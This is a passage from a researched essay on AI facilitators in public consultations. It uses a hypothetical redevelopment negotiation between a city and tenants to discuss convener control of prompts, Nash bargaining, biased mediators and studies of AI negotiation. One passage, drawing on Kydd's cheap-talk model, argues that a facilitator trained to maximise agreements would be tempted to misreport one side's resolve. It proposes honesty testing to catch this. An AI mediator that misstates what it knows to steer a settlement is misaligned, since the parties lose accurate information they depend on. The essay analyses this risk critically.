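The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal of public debate that took shape in early modern Europe, in which people set aside differences of birth and fortune and argued as if they were equals. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser (1990) objected that the inequalities were still there, and that the accepted style of debate was itself a mark of status. Her modern example is the faculty meeting, where men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, speak more often and for longer, and get more response to what they say. Fraser concluded that acting as if such differences don't exist usually helps the dominant group, and that in most cases people should discuss them openly.

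A text-based AI facilitator can carry out this pretence literally by stripping names, voices and accents from every message. That removes some of the cues people use to judge status, but a planner's message will still read like a planner's. The group also loses relevant information when it no longer knows which speakers live under the leaking roofs.

Iris Marion Young makes a related criticism of appeals to the common good in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*. When people define the common good from the dominant group's position, a demand for higher wages or more social support looks like a special interest. In the redevelopment talks, new streets would probably count as a benefit to everyone and roof repairs as a favour to the tenants, and a facilitator told to look for common ground could easily adopt that framing. Young also argues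 that hearing people as members of differently placed groups is useful because they know different things. The tenants know which of last year's repairs failed over the winter, and a council should want that information even if it has no interest in equality.

Scudder (2015) groups Young with the political scientist Lynn Sanders because both argued that allowing only rational argument favours the powerful and excludes people who communicate through emotion or rhetoric. Sanders also thought that deliberation requires social equality, which it cannot produce by itself. Many theorists of deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions get their legitimacy from reasoned discussion among those affected, have since accepted part of this criticism. Karpowitz and colleagues report that some now treat storytelling and emotion as useful parts of civic reasoning, and that others no longer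 require everyone to argue from the common good or reach consensus.

It is less clear how often equal discussion produces unequal influence. Siu presents evidence that differences in skill and status don't become differences in influence if organisers structure the deliberation to offset them. Abdullah and colleagues call the research conflicting, but they point to several recent studies in which women, people with less education and immigrants speaking a second language were less likely to speak or to sway others, even in fairly well-designed forums. Design probably explains part of the disagreement. An ordinary public meeting to which a city has added a chatbot lacks features of a well-structured forum such as recruited participants, balanced briefings and trained moderators. Fraser would not be satisfied even with good design, because she argues that people can take part as equals only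 in a society without systematic domination, which no facilitator can create.

### The objection from democratic authority

Suppose the facilitator's help raises the tenants' share from 30 units to 40. The extra ten would otherwise have paid for streets, which people outside the talks may have wanted and voted for. Those people did not choose the facilitator, can't dismiss it, and may not know it exists.

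The weaker party in the discussion may be the stronger one in local politics. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post by a British consultation specialist, reports a complaint from Wyn Evans, another practitioner, that a small group of personally affected residents dominates too many planning consultations and drowns out views more typical of the area. The traditional reply is that nobody can know a silent group is a majority. A facilitator that strengthened the tenants' association because it looked weak beside the city could be helping an organised minority against taxpayers who stayed at home.

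Young also summarizes and answers critics who worry about what happens when a public divides into groups. The political theorist Jean Elshtain feared that people who enter politics as members of fixed groups stop trying to understand one another. David Miller thought too much emphasis on difference endangers the national identity that lets groups trust each other, although he accepted that excluded groups may sometimes need special representation. Young replies that most group-based movements have tried to persuade the wider public to grant them inclusion and justice. But she shares some of the critics' concern, because members of a group usually disagree about policy. A facilitator that treated "the tenants" as having one opinion would silence some of them.

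The objection from authority is strong against the fourth and fifth degrees of intervention, where the facilitator gives one side's points extra weight or presses for a result. If a summary overstates the tenants' support, the council will act on a false idea of what residents think. The objection is much weaker against removing barriers and helping people prepare, because a council that hears the tenants' best case and rejects it still has all the authority the election gave it.

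The argument that an unelected facilitator may not tilt the discussion towards the tenants also means that an unelected official may not tilt it towards the city. A planner or a contractor, neither of them elected, will write the facilitator's instructions, and the mayor will probably never see them.

### Letting the weaker side meet alone first

A convener can give members of the weaker side time to talk among themselves before the joint session, which helps them without changing that session's rules. Researchers call this enclave deliberation. Much of the theory comes from Fraser, who observed that women, workers, people of colour, and gay men and lesbians had repeatedly found it useful to build their own arenas of discussion, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". American feminists developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" in theirs, then used them in wider debate.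 Fraser argued that without such places, people have to work out what they want "under the supervision of dominant groups". She added that some counterpublics are anti-democratic and that others exclude people in turn.

Powerful groups already meet among themselves before they deliberate with others. The city's officials will hold several meetings about the 100 units before they meet with any tenants. Abdullah and colleagues note that legislators form caucuses, and that citizens who bring proposals to New England town meetings first work on them with allies.

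Karpowitz and colleagues studied an attempt to offer the same opportunity in a public forum. In 2006 an alliance of more than 40 cities in Silicon Valley was planning a wireless broadband network, mainly to help the local economy and the agencies' own communications. Two centres at Santa Clara University recruited a panel of 12 people from groups with low rates of broadband at home, such as low-income, disabled or elderly residents. Over three weekends the panel discussed a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts at a public hearing and wrote recommendations by consensus. The researchers compared the panel's members with 15 similar people who did not take part.

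Before the conference, two thirds of panel members could explain how broadband differs from dial-up. A month afterwards, more than 90% could, a rise of 25 percentage points, against 7 in the comparison group. Members also became somewhat more trusting of other people and less inclined to think that most people are too selfish to agree on the common good. Many other attitudes, including trust in local government, did not change.

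They disagreed with each other, too. After the first weekend most saw no important disagreement in the group, but by the end all 12 could name at least one. They argued for a long time about free service for poor households. Some feared it would be second-rate, while a committed minority insisted on it. They settled on a "free or discounted" service with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price one. They also raised two subjects the organisers had left out: the privacy and security of users, and public involvement in planning the network.

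This is encouraging evidence that people with little power can deliberate well by themselves. It doesn't show that they do better alone than in a mixed group, because the study had no mixed panel, as Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was tiny, the issue was new and few people had fixed opinions about it. The panel also never had to bargain with better-off residents, so it's unclear whether meeting alone first would get the tenants a better deal in a joint session.

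The standard objection to separate meetings is that they harden positions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk among themselves. They hear more arguments for what they already believe, and they don't want to be the only one who disagrees. If the tenants spend an evening persuading each other that the city is corrupt, the joint session may be harder to run.

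Experiments suggest that this is avoidable. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, surveyed people's attitudes to immigration, invited those with clearly permissive or restrictive views to discuss it, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Participants with anti-immigrant views became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, which the researchers attributed to the discussion's rules and norms. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a laboratory experiment with 216 participants, groups divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion consistently moved the division towards fairness benchmarks.

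However, both studies grouped people by opinion, and the tenants share a landlord but may not share a view. Abdullah and colleagues prefer to form enclaves around a shared social position because people in the same position may still disagree. *Talking with like-minded people*, by Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, is more relevant to power. It suggests that people less equipped for political disagreement can find it easier to engage in politics among their peers.

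Not every hardening of views is a failure. Karpowitz and colleagues give the example of American abolitionists in the early 1800s, whose position looked extreme but was right. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* that people who became more extreme after deliberating did not differ in social background, thinking or emotional profile from people who became more moderate. The tenants may leave their own meeting asking for more because they have finally added up the cost of the repairs.

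Software makes such meetings easier to hold. A model could run a session for the tenants on any evening, in several languages, and answer their questions about the budget. But if the city's contractor stores the transcript, the tenants are again under the supervision that Fraser described. For the session to be useful, they would need to control the record and decide what goes to the joint talks. The model would also have to present them with the best opposing arguments, much as the briefing paper and the public hearing did in Silicon Valley.

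### What the convener controls

In the redevelopment talks, the city is party, host and client. Most of its influence over the facilitator comes before anyone types a message.

The officials' advantage begins with choosing the vendor, though purchasing rules on AI neutrality may narrow their options. If the vendor's software is proprietary, the tenants cannot inspect it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), a press release from the German foundation, lists dependence on closed systems among the difficulties public institutions face.

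When a city is one of the parties, it writes the question and decides whom to invite. Most tenants with jobs will miss a meeting at two on a weekday afternoon, and software can't make up for their absence later. As Consultation Guru points out, analysing the discussion better doesn't make the participants more representative of everyone the decision affects.

Briefing material is a less visible means of control. Karpowitz and colleagues warn that organisers may subtly marginalise some views through their choice of papers, participants and experts. The city's briefing could be accurate in every line and still omit the cost of leaving a roof unrepaired for another five years. A model that answers questions only from the briefing will repeat that omission to everyone who asks.

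The officials also control the prompt. Suppose they have privately decided that repairs will get 20 units, and they ask only how to spend those 20. They instruct the model to give everyone equal turns, keep the tone constructive, stay within the approved budget and bring people back to the question when they stray. A tenant asks why so much of the money is going to commercial buildings. The model thanks her and brings her back to the question. It would do the same if the city's planner asked, but the planner has no reason to. Both sides get equal time and equal space in the summary. A reviewer could swap the names of the two sides, run the discussion again and find the same treatment.

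That facilitator is impartial, but it has also kept 80 of the city's 100 units out of the discussion. Abdullah and colleagues point out that people often frame issues and choices from the perspective of the powerful while presenting them as neutral. Such framing is hard to see in an AI facilitator's transcript because the decision that favoured the city happened before the transcript began.

When the talks end, the city receives the report. It can publish the summary without the transcript, shelve the report, or cite the tenants' attendance as a sign of support. The OECD describes "tick-the-box" consultations, which governments hold mainly to satisfy a legal requirement. Tenants who expect this might reasonably stay away. Young took that possibility seriously in a later dialogue between a deliberative democrat and an activist who regards such forums as window dressing. Talisse (2005), in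 *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defended deliberation and challenged activists in turn. A boycott makes more sense for the tenants the less the city has committed to do with the result.

### How governments are using AI with citizens

The OECD's collection of 50 cases, a joint project with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, is the widest survey of actual practice. It covers nine types of use, including translation, transcription, chatbots, moderation, live facilitation and the analysis of large numbers of submissions. The OECD finds that tools for analysing submissions, answering citizens' questions and translating are the most widespread, and that local governments are leading the trend. The researchers collected the cases through desk research, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

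The OECD also separates the "front office", where citizens deal with government, from the "back office", where civil servants work among themselves. A participant can argue with a live facilitator in the front office, but if a back-office program sorts her comment under the wrong theme a week later, she is much less likely to find out and object.

Dembrane, a Dutch start-up, does some of that back-office work during the session. According to Consultation Guru, participants scan a code, record their small-group conversations on their own phones, and can get an analysis of the themes before they go home, which they can then check, challenge and refine. The company reports almost 3,000 projects and about 6,000 hours of recorded dialogue in two years. It has worked with the cities of Amsterdam and Vienna, and has supported a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg and peacebuilding projects in Northern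 Ireland.

Letting participants challenge the analysis takes some control away from the convener. The people who raised a theme are well placed to notice when it's missing, and the British government's Consult was poor at detecting missing themes. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a paper on deliberative technology, gives another reason to allow such challenges. Participants who can question a first-pass summary still do some of the work of making sense of their discussion, and handing over all of that work removes much of what makes it a deliberation. But Consultation Guru's account doesn't identify who commissioned each project or who settled disputes over the analysis, or show whether any city changed a decision as a result.

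People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* describes a community dialogue in Derry in which an AI tool helps facilitators find common ground. The convener keeps human facilitators between the model and the group, who can reject a bad suggestion on the spot. It is less clear whether participants could too. The same article mentions a chatbot in Bogotá that helps residents use public services and give their opinions.

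Bertelsmann Stiftung reports two slightly older cases with firmer figures. In 2024, an AI tool in Cambridge, England, cut the time needed to analyse written contributions to a public consultation by about half. The same year, Sitra, a Finnish innovation agency, used Polis, a platform on which people vote on each other's short statements, to consult more than 18,000 people on the question "What do you think, Finland?" The foundation mentions no policy change resulting from either consultation. Officials in Cambridge may have used the time saved to read the responses more carefully, but saving time mostly benefits the convener.

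None of these accounts documents a recommendation that changed a decision, which is the result citizens doubt most. In the OECD's 2023 survey of trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, and that share had fallen since 2021. The OECD also reports general agreement in the literature that AI cannot fix the disconnect between participation and decisions.

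### Remedies outside the conversation

A better prompt won't fix a question that the convener has rigged, so the remedies have to begin before the talks.

The city and the tenants could appoint the facilitator jointly. Karpowitz and colleagues report that organisers of civic forums already often give control over the participants, the framing and the agenda to intermediaries with no stake in the outcome, or to groups whose members have competing interests. In Silicon Valley, an advisory panel of 11 people from local government, community organisations and industry approved the plans for recruitment, the briefing paper and the choice of experts. The director of the network project had a seat on the panel but did not control the process. However, either side can block a joint appointment, and delay suits the city better than tenants with leaking roofs. The parties would need to agree in advance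 on an outside body to choose the facilitator if they can't.

Shared control of the prompt would work in a similar way. Both sides would see the full instructions and every document the model can consult, and neither could change them alone. The tenants would also need a trial run and a technical adviser, since it is hard to predict what a model will do just by reading its prompt. The OECD recommends that governments be transparent about their use of AI, consider open-source tools and involve citizens in governing them. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, proposes independent audits of algorithms and AI platforms run in the public interest. His proposal concerns ballot initiatives, but auditors could check a facilitator too. The simplest protection may be a rule that participants can add to the agenda, as the Silicon Valley panel did. With that rule in the prompt, the tenant who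 asked about the commercial buildings would have got an answer.

Independent funding is harder to arrange. As long as the city pays the whole bill, the vendor has an incentive to please it. Two Californian foundations and Santa Clara University supported the broadband study, but foundations have their own aims, and few will fund facilitation for a dispute about roofs. DemNext wants governments to invest in shared digital infrastructure that distributes power instead of concentrating it. That money would still come from government, so a body independent of government would need to control how it is spent.

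Finally, the council could bind itself to publish the group's report unedited and reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for anything it rejects. Of the four remedies, this one fits best with an elected government's authority, because the council still makes the decision and gives up only the option of not responding. But a city can now abuse this process by having a language model draft a polite refusal of every recommendation in a few minutes, so a named councillor should be responsible for the replies and have to defend them in public.

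## How a neutral procedure passes unequal bargaining power into the agreement

Even if the city and the tenants appoint the facilitator jointly, share control of its prompt and agree to discuss all 100 units, the city would lose less than the tenants if the talks failed. Bargaining theory gives a way to calculate how much of that advantage carries into the agreement when the facilitator favours neither side.

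### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational parties would share the gains from an agreement. A party's gain is whatever it gets beyond its fallback, and Nash's rule picks the division that makes the two gains, multiplied together, as large as possible. Later versions add a bargaining weight for each party, to stand for advantages such as patience or skill. If the city gets x units and the tenants get y, with fallbacks a and b and weights w and 1 − w, the solution maximises

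(x − a)ʷ × (y − b)¹⁻ʷ, where x + y = 100.

If every unit is worth the same to a party as the one before, this comes down to simple arithmetic. Each party first gets its fallback, and the two then divide what is left according to the weights:

x = a + w(100 − a − b)

y = b + (1 − w)(100 − a − b)

Nash showed that the version with equal weights follows from four assumptions: the parties don't pass up an agreement that would be better for all of them; the scale used to measure each party's satisfaction doesn't affect the result; removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice; and parties in identical positions get identical results. The last assumption is a mathematical form of impartiality, since the formula takes into account each party's fallback but not who the party is.

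### Dividing the 100 units

Suppose that without a deal the city would have the equivalent of 40 units, because it could shelve the project and spend its money elsewhere, while the tenants would have only 10. An agreement worth 100 units in total would then add 50 to what the parties already have. With equal weights, each side gains 25, which leaves the city with 65 and the tenants with 35.

| Case | City's fallback | Tenants' fallback | Weights (city, tenants) | City gets | Tenants get |
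|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 65 | 35 |
| Tenants' fallback improves | 40 | 30 | 0.5, 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| City's fallback worsens | 20 | 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| Facilitator secures an equal split | 40 | 10 | 0.2, 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Tenants take the whole gain | 40 | 10 | 0, 1 | 40 | 60 |

At the starting point, the city's fallback is 30 units better than the tenants'. Both sides gain the same amount from the deal, so the city's share of the agreement is also 30 units bigger. Stulberg, who did not regard a difference in power as a problem of justice, could accept that. For anyone who can't, the two best-known alternatives to Nash's rule give the same result. One equalises the parties' gains, and the other keeps them in proportion to the most each party could have gained. Both start from the fallbacks, and here both give the city 65 and the tenants 35.

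The tenants get even less if they are afraid of the talks collapsing. If their satisfaction rises only with the square root of what they get, the first few units matter most to them, and Nash's rule gives them about 32 units.

Outside support can change the result even if the facilitator behaves the same way. If a legal aid group's offer to take their case to court raises the tenants' fallback to 30, the split becomes 55 and 45.

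Accurate information can have the same effect. Suppose the tenants could have used a state repair fund, which made their real fallback 30, but neither side knew and both bargained as if it were 10. They would settle on 65 and 35, with the tenants getting 35. A facilitator that told both sides about the fund would move the result to 55 and 45. But correcting a mistake can also hurt the weaker side. If both sides believed the fund was open when it had closed last year, the correction would lower the tenants' share from 45 to 35. A facilitator is impartial if it corrects every important mistake it finds, and equalising if it corrects only those that hurt the tenants.

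With the original fallbacks, an equal split requires weights of 0.2 for the city and 0.8 for the tenants, so that the tenants take 40 of the 50 units the agreement creates. A facilitator cannot set these weights directly. It would have to keep proposing such splits and arguing for them, which is the fifth degree of intervention.

Even then, the tenants can't get more than 60, however hard the facilitator presses, because the city will walk away from anything below 40. They can get more only if something worsens the city's fallback, such as a court order to repair the roofs.

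The facilitator also has to guess the most the city will accept. Suppose the tenants could have 35 units for certain, but the facilitator encourages them to make a final demand for 50. If the city refuses, they get only 10. On average, the demand leaves them better off only if the city is more than 62.5% likely to accept, and the tenants bear the loss if the facilitator misjudges that likelihood.

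### What the formula leaves out

Nash's model assumes that the parties know what they want at the start and don't change their minds, but people in a deliberation may. If an engineer persuades the city that neglected roofs will cost far more in five years, the city may come to want the repairs itself, which leaves less to bargain over. The formula can include the city's new preference but not the quality of the engineer's reasons. It is also little help with the panel of five, whose members aren't trading anything and whose majority can decide by vote. It fits best when the parties can no longer persuade each other and still have something to divide.

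The formula also assumes that the total is fixed at 100 units, but real parties can often increase the total by finding terms that help one side more than they hurt the other. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested whether a neutral AI could find such terms. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. In one condition, after a pair reached a deal, a language model interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence. It then proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

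Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this condition rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among people without this help. Some of that difference may come from the attention people received in an interview or the appeal of a "win-win" offer, since the comparison group got neither.

The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. It mostly added other terms, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Nash's formula predicts something like this, because the signed deal had become each party's new fallback. If the city and the tenants had signed at 65 and 35, and a model then found another ten units of value, equal weights would give them 70 and 40, leaving both better off but the gap still at 30.

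Untrained people may be worse than AI at spotting such trades. In Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by an AI. They had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators suggested more trade-offs than the human ones and reduced negative emotion more. The evidence that they also produced larger joint gains was only marginally significant.

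Yang and Nyarko argue that people have less to fear from confiding in the AI once the price is settled. Before then, a buyer who admits to an urgent deadline gives the seller a reason to hold out for more.

### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

A facilitator can easily tell both sides about a repair fund, because anyone can check that it exists, but it's much harder to check whether the tenants would go to court. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied claims of this second kind in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), an article about war and diplomacy. He treated mediation as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that people can send without giving anything up and that may therefore be false.

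In Kydd's model, one side is content with how things stand and must decide how much to concede. It doesn't know whether its opponent would fight over a small offer or accept it, but the mediator has some evidence. If she says the opponent would fight, and the first side believes her, it offers more and war becomes less likely. If she says the opponent would accept a small offer, the first side offers less and war becomes more likely.

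A mediator who has no preference about the terms and wants only to avoid war will say that the opponent is ready to fight, whatever her evidence suggests. The first side knows this, so it learns nothing from her warning. The formulas and sample values in Kydd's 2002 working paper show how strong her temptation to mislead is. When her evidence suggests that the opponent will probably give way, the chance of war is 20% if she reports this honestly and about 3% if she claims the opposite and the first side believes her.

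A mediator who partly shares the first side's interests wants it to get good terms and would tell it when it could safely offer less, so it has reason to listen when she advises it to offer more. Kydd gives her a payoff of mx from a settlement that gives the first side x, and a fixed loss if there is war. She tells the truth only when m, her bias, lies between two positive limits, about 0.8 and 1.4 with the sample values. Below the lower limit, she is too keen on peace to be truthful. Above the upper limit, she would urge the first side to make large demands even when it would prefer to be careful if it knew what she knew.

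In the redevelopment talks, the city is most likely to believe a warning that the tenants will sue if it comes from someone who leans towards the city. So the tenants could benefit from a mediator who is biased against them.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, could not convince Argentina's generals that the British would fight for the Falkland Islands. In 1999 Russia, which was close to Serbia, sent an envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, who persuaded Slobodan Milošević to accept a deal over Kosovo, reportedly by warning that NATO was preparing to invade. But NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, so Milošević had other reasons to believe the warning.

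The argument covers only private resolve. Kydd allows that the parties might believe a neutral expert about something neither of them knows, such as the effects of an agreement. The city therefore has no special reason to doubt a neutral facilitator's estimate of repair costs. A mediator with a reputation to protect may also tell the truth about resolve, but that reputation is hard to earn, because if the city makes a generous offer and the tenants accept, nobody finds out whether they would have sued.

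A model trained to produce as many agreements as possible is close to Kydd's peace-only mediator, and parties would be wise to discount its warnings. Hale and Gratch gave their human mediators a similar incentive by paying them a bonus only if the dispute ended in agreement. But developers can test a model's honesty in a way that nobody could have tested Haig's, by giving the model evidence that one side will back down and checking, over thousands of trial runs, whether it reports this accurately.

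More basically, an AI facilitator that sees only the transcript has little evidence to report. Kydd assumes that the mediator learns about the parties' resolve from other sources, because a party that would bluff to its opponent would also bluff to the mediator. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, whom Yang and Nyarko cite, concluded in 2010 that adding a mediator does not by itself give rational parties a reason to disclose what they know.

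### Later work on biased mediators

Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* reaches a different result for mediators who have to persuade two parties that they can trust each other. Mediators who favour a side fail, and so do those who only want cooperation. The mediator needs to have a stake in the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not fear conflict too much. A mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can succeed despite a limited amount of bias or indifference. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that mediators from democracies have more to lose by deceiving people, because their press is more likely to expose them. Bias is therefore only one of several things that can make a mediator believable.

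Isak Svensson, a Swedish peace researcher, compared biased and neutral mediators in civil wars in *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009). Biased mediation was more likely to lead to agreements with terms such as power-sharing and outside security guarantees. Svensson argued that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and may hurry, while biased ones insist on terms that protect the side they favor. This is a second argument for biased mediators, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing their messages. But states choose which wars to mediate, so biased and neutral mediators may have faced different kinds of conflict. Many of these states also have money or troops to back a deal, which an AI facilitator does not.

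The mediator's behaviour during the talks also matters. In *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, Carnevale and Choi argue from laboratory research and anecdotes that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially when acting even-handedly.

Aytekin (2025), in *The Ethics of Neutrality in International Mediation*, makes a moral case against strict neutrality. In the Bosnian war, European mediators kept an equal distance from all sides and so, Aytekin argues, effectively endorsed battlefield gains. The Oslo talks gave Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization formal parity, which disregarded Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. Because Aytekin offers these cases as illustrations and not as a systematic comparison, they support the claim that a neutral procedure can preserve an imbalance but can't show that a partisan mediator would have achieved more.

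None of this supports hidden partisanship. In Kydd's model, the mediator's advice persuades because everyone knows which way she leans. The city and the tenants could keep a neutral facilitator and still get much of the same benefit if each side's own adviser examined the evidence. If the city's lawyer reads the tenants' draft claim and concludes that they will probably sue, the city hears this from someone on its own side.

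### When AI agents of unequal ability negotiate

Those advisers may also be AI systems, or the parties may have AI agents bargain for them. The quality of each party's agent then becomes another source of unequal power. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses its title term for the gaps in power and results that can arise when some people have more or better AI agents than others, or when some have none.

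Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the effect with real goods. In December 2025 the AI company had agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average (about 13% of the mean price) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (about 12%). People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

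The participants didn't notice that weaker agents got them worse deals. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the outcome. Tenants with a weaker agent might therefore not realise they were losing, and better instructions might not help them.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gaps in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property, using older models. The baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. When a weaker model replaced one copy, it took in 9.5% less on average as the seller and paid roughly 2% more as the buyer.

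Equally capable parties can still end up with an unequal split. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model bargained as buyer and seller over the price of one good. In the shortest version, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When the agents knew only that a mutually profitable price existed, GPT-5.1 sellers took 68.8% of the gains on average if they made the offer and 27.4% if they received it. When both agents knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value, sellers took 97.3% if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it.

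Longer talks reduced the effect of who started for some models. With six messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took a 74.5% share when they started and 32.6% when they didn't, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% and 17.4%. A facilitator that gives the city and the tenants equal turns should therefore also consider who makes the first and last offers, or collect both sides' offers at once. If it reveals both fallbacks, it should leave time for counter-offers.

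Some agents don't respond to fallbacks as Nash's formula assumes. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models playing sellers with poor alternatives and little time still opened with extreme demands. Models also tended to concede more when their position was strong. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted but did not use this to plan their concessions, and that opening offers had more influence. An agent like this negotiating for the tenants might ignore their weak position, which could win them a better deal or end the talks.

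Weaker models can also waste value that both sides could have shared. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining and found efficiency of 98.9% for flagship models and 91.0% for the most basic ones.

None of these experiments tested whether a mediator could narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker agent. Erdogan and colleagues tried a mediator that aimed for the largest total gain that both agents would accept. With full information, it came close to the maximum, but a large total can still go mostly to one side.

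*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: baseline services for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It describes an easy solution as unlikely. In the redevelopment talks, baseline services would be fairly simple to provide, because the city could pay for both sides to use the same model. The tenants would no longer lose units because the city had a better agent, but their agent would still have less information about repair costs and would still bargain from a fallback of 10.

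## Who speaks, and what help the weaker side receives

A facilitator can do little about the tenants' fallback, but it can affect who speaks at the meeting. If the one tenant who knows which repairs failed last winter stays silent, both sides will bargain without that information. Researchers were slow to study how AI facilitation affects who speaks. Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), in *AI and Deliberation*, sorted 171 articles on AI in online discussions by the democratic ideal they served, and found 115 on rational argument and far fewer on equality. They collected the articles in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and most of the useful experiments came later.

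### How a program decides when to step in

The program that Córdova and colleagues built uses one prompt to score three possible moves (a summary, a nudge or a devil's advocate message) and another to write the message. It steps in only when the highest score is above 70.

The scoring prompt lists what should raise or lower each score. A nudge scores higher when one or two people dominate, when somebody hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten messages, or when a member has offered only general remarks. It scores lower when the discussion has barely started or the program has just nudged someone. A summary scores higher when people are discussing several things at once or ask what they have covered. A devil's advocate message scores higher when everyone agrees quickly.

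The prompt also defines a score of 80 to 100 as a strong need and 60 to 70 as a moderate one, so with a threshold of 70 a moderate need never triggers a message. The researchers tested this setting on pilot conversations because they wanted the program to avoid both constant interruptions and overlooking a silent member. In the redevelopment talks, a lower threshold would bring in quiet tenants sooner, but the program would also interrupt speakers more often.

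For a nudge, the second prompt instructs the model to pick the person who has contributed the least substance and politely invite them to speak, in at most 75 words. In the version that addresses the whole group, the prompt also lists the topics on which each member has private information, but not the information itself, so the model can ask people about something they know. A city could give its facilitator a similar list, noting that the tenants have seen the roofs and the engineers the bills.

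A trigger can be much simpler. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a research project with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker as collaborators, pairs people who disagree and counts their words. A program invites one person to say more if they have recently written less than about half as much as the other. A separate program handles conflict and must wait at least eight messages between interventions. Anyone can check a word count afterwards, whereas a model's judgement that a nudge deserved 74 points is hard to dispute. But a model may recognise that somebody has made the decisive point in six words. Developers can also train a model to choose when to intervene instead of writing the rules by hand.

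### Better decisions without more equal speech

Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online and put them in 138 groups of three. Some groups had no facilitator, some had one that addressed everyone, and in the rest each member had one that only they could see. The groups voted on job candidates who were rated on ten qualities. Every member saw the ratings for four of these qualities, plus two that the other members couldn't see. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for that candidate, which earned each of them a bonus.

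Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with a private facilitator and the same number with a public one. Taking the two kinds together, facilitation multiplied the odds of success by about 2.7, though with so few groups the true figure could plausibly be from 1.3 to 5.6.

The facilitators did not achieve this by making people speak more equally. Inequality in word counts, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone writes the same amount), averaged about 0.19, with no significant difference between conditions. In a group of three, that corresponds to shares of roughly 19%, 33% and 48%. The groups were fairly balanced to begin with, so the facilitators had little to correct, and nudges reached fewer people than summaries or devil's advocate messages did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about meetings in which two officials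 do nearly all the talking.

Facilitation did change what people talked about. Groups with a public facilitator brought out an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private facilitators had no clear effect on that number, but their groups repeated commonly known facts about half as often. Both kinds of facilitator led to nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. More agreement is useful when there is a right answer and a bonus for unanimity, but the lone member of the panel of five might feel it as pressure to give in.

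Participants rated the public facilitator higher than the private one on all eight survey questions about the facilitator, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. Some participants with a private facilitator disliked that other members were getting different messages. The participants were all strangers working towards a shared bonus, while the city and the tenants would have much more reason to be suspicious of what a facilitator was telling the other side.

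### When everyone contributes and the decision doesn't improve

Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research got less encouraging results in a larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw an opening message asking everyone to share what they knew, and some had an untrained human facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as their facilitator. It posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

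More people took part when the AI facilitated. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 47% of the groups with a human facilitator and 39% of those with no help. Its groups also mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than the groups with no help. The least active members contributed more, and the most active contributed about as much as before. One likely reason is that the AI addressed somebody by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages.

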